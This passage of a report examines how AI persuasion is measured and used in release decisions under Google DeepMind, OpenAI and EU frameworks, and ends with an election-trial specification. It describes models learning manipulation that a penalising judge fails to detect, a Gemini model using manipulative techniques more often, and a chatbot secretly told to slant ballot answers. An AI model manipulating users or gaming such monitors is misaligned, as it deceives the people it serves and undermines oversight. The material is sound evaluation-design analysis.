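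Testing a predictor on randomly held-out trials would hide these problems. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model with no data on Adidas may still have learned from data on Nike and Reebok. Similarly, a predictor tested on one version of GPT-5 could have learned from another. A fairer test would be to train the predictor only on trials of older models and have it predict results for the next generation, then do the same with topics and countries it hadn't seen. Holding out countries matters because the election chatbots had effects several times larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States.

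Gordon and colleagues recommend that ad platforms keep running experiments in the background, especially on kinds of campaign they have little data about, and adding the results to the training data. The equivalent for AI would be to run a few human trials of each new model. These would show whether the old predictions were still roughly right, and would cost far less than testing the model on every topic.

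### Training against a proxy

A proxy can also stop predicting persuasion once someone trains a model to score well on it. Suppose a judge gives a reply one point for each good argument and one for each phrase that echoes the reader's words. Among ordinary replies, careful ones may have more of both, so the score predicts persuasion fairly well. If a developer then trains a model to get higher scores, the model learns to echo, because echoing is easier than finding good arguments. Its score rises while its effect on readers stays the same.

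Chen and colleagues' study of ChangeMyView suggests that real model judges have this kind of weakness, since they favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Training a model against those judges would reward it for repeating what the reader had already written, which is the opposite of what seemed to work on people.

In advertising, the bidder earned a fee for each attributed sale, so it learned to find people who would buy anyway. PIE could fail in a similar way. If a platform uses PIE's predictions to decide who sees the ads, as Meta's incremental attribution option does with similar predictions, the delivery system may find people for whom the predictions are too high. The old experiments can't reveal this because they took place before the system began using the predictions to choose who sees the ads.

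Training a model to lower its score is the more dangerous case for AI safety. A developer might penalize a model whenever a judge detects false urgency or an appeal to guilt. The judge would then count fewer manipulative techniques whether the model had become less manipulative or had learned forms of manipulation that the judge doesn't recognize. A predictor trained to associate low counts with small effects would rate the model as safe, even if its effect on people hadn't changed.

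Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and by repeating human trials afterward. In the *Science* experiments, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models with a reward model, a system that scores possible replies, and then measured how far those models moved people's opinions.

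## How persuasion measurements feed decisions about releasing AI models

A developer deciding whether to release a new model may need up to three different measurements of its persuasiveness. One model may change minds very effectively when a propagandist instructs it to, yet never try to with ordinary users. Another may flatter and frighten people without being instructed to, but change few minds.

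| What the developer wants to know | Evaluation that measures it |
|---|---|
| Efficacy: how far the model moves people who are made to talk to it | A randomized trial with paid participants and a model told to persuade them |
| Propensity: how often it tries to manipulate people when nobody has told it to | Ordinary prompts or real chats, with a count of manipulative replies |
| Population effect: how much it changes what people believe or do in everyday use | A field experiment, or a trial result multiplied by an estimate of how many people have such conversations |

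Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is evidence about propensity. It covered models already in use, so it could inform Anthropic's decision about its next release but not the decision to release those models.

Researchers can also ask a model to argue for something harmful and record whether it tries. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory. GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini models have got worse. Refusals make misuse harder, but they don't show how persuasive a model would be if someone got around them.

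### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level". Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one would reasonably expect severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory. Measurements enter the decision in three steps:

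1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests it against an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.
2. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. It may then add safeguards, or change the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.
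3. If the model reaches the critical level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how this worked for one model. Like the larger DeepMind study, a trial with 610 people in the UK compared the effects of reading cards with those of talking to a persuasive model that could use manipulative techniques. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. The trial detected no difference between the two models' effects, and Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

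Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision. This increase didn't count against it in the threshold decision, which relied mainly on efficacy. Relying on efficacy makes sense for misuse, because a propagandist will tell the model to manipulate people anyway. But a model could become more manipulative toward ordinary users without getting closer to the threshold. Google said it would keep monitoring the increase and look into further safeguards.

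The trial was also too small to show that the two models were equally persuasive. Only 421 people talked to a model. By the sample-size formula used for ad experiments, even a trial with 421 people per model could reliably detect only differences in petition signing of about 10 percentage points or more. Google's written results don't include a number for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it Gemini 3 Pro was.

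For later versions of a model, Google repeats the full assessment only if new capabilities or better performance could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. It judges this partly from the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run shorter versions of its risk tests. General benchmark scores might not reflect a change in persuasiveness like the one between the two GPT-4o versions in the *Science* experiments.

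### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

An early version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

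OpenAI didn't assess persuasion against each of the five criteria. Immediacy is probably the hardest one for persuasion to meet, since opinions shift gradually and often shift back. But if persuasion swings an election, the result is difficult to undo.

Outside observers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had been one of the original framework's best features and was no longer even listed as a risk for further research. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher told the magazine that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, partly because it is hard to evaluate before release. Other developers still list persuasion as a risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management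 Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk.

OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

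In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework has no critical level for persuasion, so no persuasion result could lead to the same finding.

Monitoring can work well against organized misuse. An investigator who finds a thousand fake accounts run by one group can close them without knowing whether they changed anyone's mind. But chat logs can't show what ordinary users would have believed without the chatbot. OpenAI could learn more by giving a new model to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves. That would measure how the new model's effect differs from the old one's, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

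### The EU's rules

Whether the EU's AI Act bans a manipulative technique depends on harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testing before release also has to cover the manipulative behaviour itself, because developers can observe it at that stage, while most of the harm would come later.

The Act also places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. The experts who led the drafting give Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models subject to the duties.

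Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. For each of these risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It may release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it.

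A company may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for these four. OpenAI's published framework therefore seems to fall short of the code on manipulation. However, it is a public summary, and the full version that signatories must show the EU's AI Office may contain tiers. Google has a tier, but only its alert thresholds make terms like "substantially" and "severe" measurable.

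Under the code, evaluations must have external validity, meaning their results should hold outside the test. They must also match how people are expected to use the model. A conversation that people start only because they are paid doesn't meet that standard on its own.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, but a company can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already assessed as safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question. This is a weak safeguard for persuasion, because the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared ranked models so differently that a company's choice of benchmark could determine whether outsiders test its model.

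### What a wrong estimate costs

An advertiser who overestimates an ad's effect wastes money, as the shoe shop did, but can stop the campaign once the error is discovered. A developer who underestimates a model's effect may release one that helps someone swing a close election or persuade people to hand over their savings. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't restore lost savings. A developer who overestimates the effect may withhold a useful model, such as one that would have honestly persuaded people to see a doctor about a symptom they were ignoring.

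Suppose that releasing a harmful model would do damage H, that withholding a harmless one would forgo a benefit B, and that the model has a probability p of being harmful. Releasing it is better on average if

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B ÷ (B + H)

If releasing a harmful model would do nine times as much harm as releasing a harmless one would do good, the developer should withhold any model with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Nobody can reliably estimate that harm or benefit for persuasion, but the more the harm exceeds the benefit, the stronger the evidence of safety has to be.

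A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether its persuasive effect is clearly below a harmful level, while advertisers usually want to know whether an ad's effect is clearly above zero. Small trials often miss real effects, so releasing any model that shows no statistically significant effect would reward weak testing. A better rule is to set the largest tolerable effect in advance and release the model only if the whole confidence interval lies below it.

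### Worst plausible conditions or expected harm

Developers can test a model under the worst plausible conditions, since people who misuse it will write the best instructions they can and pick the audience that is easiest to sway. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The same caution makes sense for persuasion. Google's trial gave the models instructions but didn't report training them to persuade, and such training made models more persuasive in the *Science* experiments.

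But almost any capable model looks alarming under such conditions. A developer that withheld every model that moved opinions by 10 points when participants were paid to talk with it would have withheld GPT-4.5. The teacher's video about college fees initially persuaded people as much as a chatbot did, and nobody proposes banning it. Comparing a model with older ones or with reading material helps interpret the result, but it doesn't show how many people the model would influence.

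Developers can instead estimate expected harm by multiplying the chance of misuse by the number of people reached, the lasting effect on each, and the harm from each changed mind. Google moved in this direction in 2025, when it began assessing the additional harm a model might do in the real world instead of focusing mainly on its capability. It also considers how widely it will release the model and whether similar models are already public. The field experiment on basic income showed how much smaller effects can be in everyday use than in a paid conversation.

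Before a model is released, most estimates of its persuasive effect are guesses, and the company making them usually wants to release the model, much as ad agencies had a stake in the results they reported. An estimate based on large numbers of users can also miss harm to a few important ones, such as a minister who relies on a slanted chatbot.

If five companies have equally persuasive models, each can correctly argue that its own adds little risk beyond what its rivals' models already pose, although together they may add a lot. OpenAI allows this argument for its tracked risks, but only if relaxing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

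A developer can start by estimating the harm under the worst plausible conditions, with a determined misuser and the largest plausible audience. If that harm would be tolerable, the developer can release the model without knowing exactly how many people would be exposed. If not, the decision depends on exposure, and the developer needs evidence about it. Under the EU code, companies must at least match the methods of likely misusers and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

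### A specification for one evaluation

A company might want to replace the model behind its popular chatbot a few months before an election in which the ballot includes several measures that voters know little about. It might worry that a hacker or a rogue employee could secretly instruct the chatbot to slant its answers about one of these measures.

| Part of the evaluation | Specification |
|---|---|
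| Assignment | A computer randomly puts 9,000 adults into three equal groups. It also randomly gives each person a side, for or against a ballot measure in another state. |
| Treatment | People ask the new model whatever they like about the measure. It has a hidden instruction to favour their assigned side. |
| Control arm | People do the same with the new model, but its instruction is to answer evenly. |
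| Comparison arm | People do the same with the current model, which has the hidden instruction. |
| Outcome | Each person chooses which of two campaign groups, one on each side, gets a dollar from the researchers. |
| Follow-up | People choose right after the conversation and again, with a new dollar, four weeks later. The later choice is the main result. |
| Exposure estimate | Past chats and a voter survey suggest that 2% of voters would ask the chatbot about a given measure, and at most 5%. |
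| Largest tolerable effect | A shift of 0.5 percentage points in the vote. |

The effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups in how often people choose their assigned side. People in the control group have an assigned side too, but their chatbot isn't given it. They also talk to the new model, so the comparison separates the effect of the slant from the effect of learning about the measure. If news coverage makes the measure more popular during the four weeks, it affects all three groups equally.

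The researchers contact everyone again, including people who quit the conversation, and compare the groups as they were randomly assigned. If 2,500 people per group answer and their earlier opinions explain half the variance in their choices, the standard error is one percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval extends about two points either side of the estimate. The researchers also use a short factual quiz to check whether the slanted answers left people with false beliefs, which would help distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

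The company divides the tolerable shift in the vote (0.5 points) by the highest plausible exposure (0.05) to get a limit of 10 points for the trial. It commits to the following decisions before seeing any results.

| Effect after four weeks | 95% confidence interval | Shift in the vote at 5% exposure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 to 6 | 0.1 to 0.3 points | Release the model |
| 9 points | 7 to 11 | 0.35 to 0.55 points | Release it only with ballot questions redirected to official information, and run a larger trial |
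| 13 points | 11 to 15 | 0.55 to 0.75 points | Withhold it until a new trial shows that safeguards have brought the effect below the limit |

The comparison arm shows whether withholding the new model would protect voters. If the current model also shifts choices by 13 points, voters already face the same risk, and the company needs to add safeguards to that model.

The EU code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The four-week follow-up alone would take all of that, so the company would have to start early. For a minor update, it could use a cheaper proxy, calibrated on past trials, to decide whether a new trial is necessary.

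The exposure estimate can also be wrong, so the company keeps measuring exposure after release. If 10% of voters start asking the chatbot about a measure, the limit falls to 5 points. A result of 4 points, with an interval reaching 6, would then no longer be acceptable, and the company would have to redirect ballot questions to official information.
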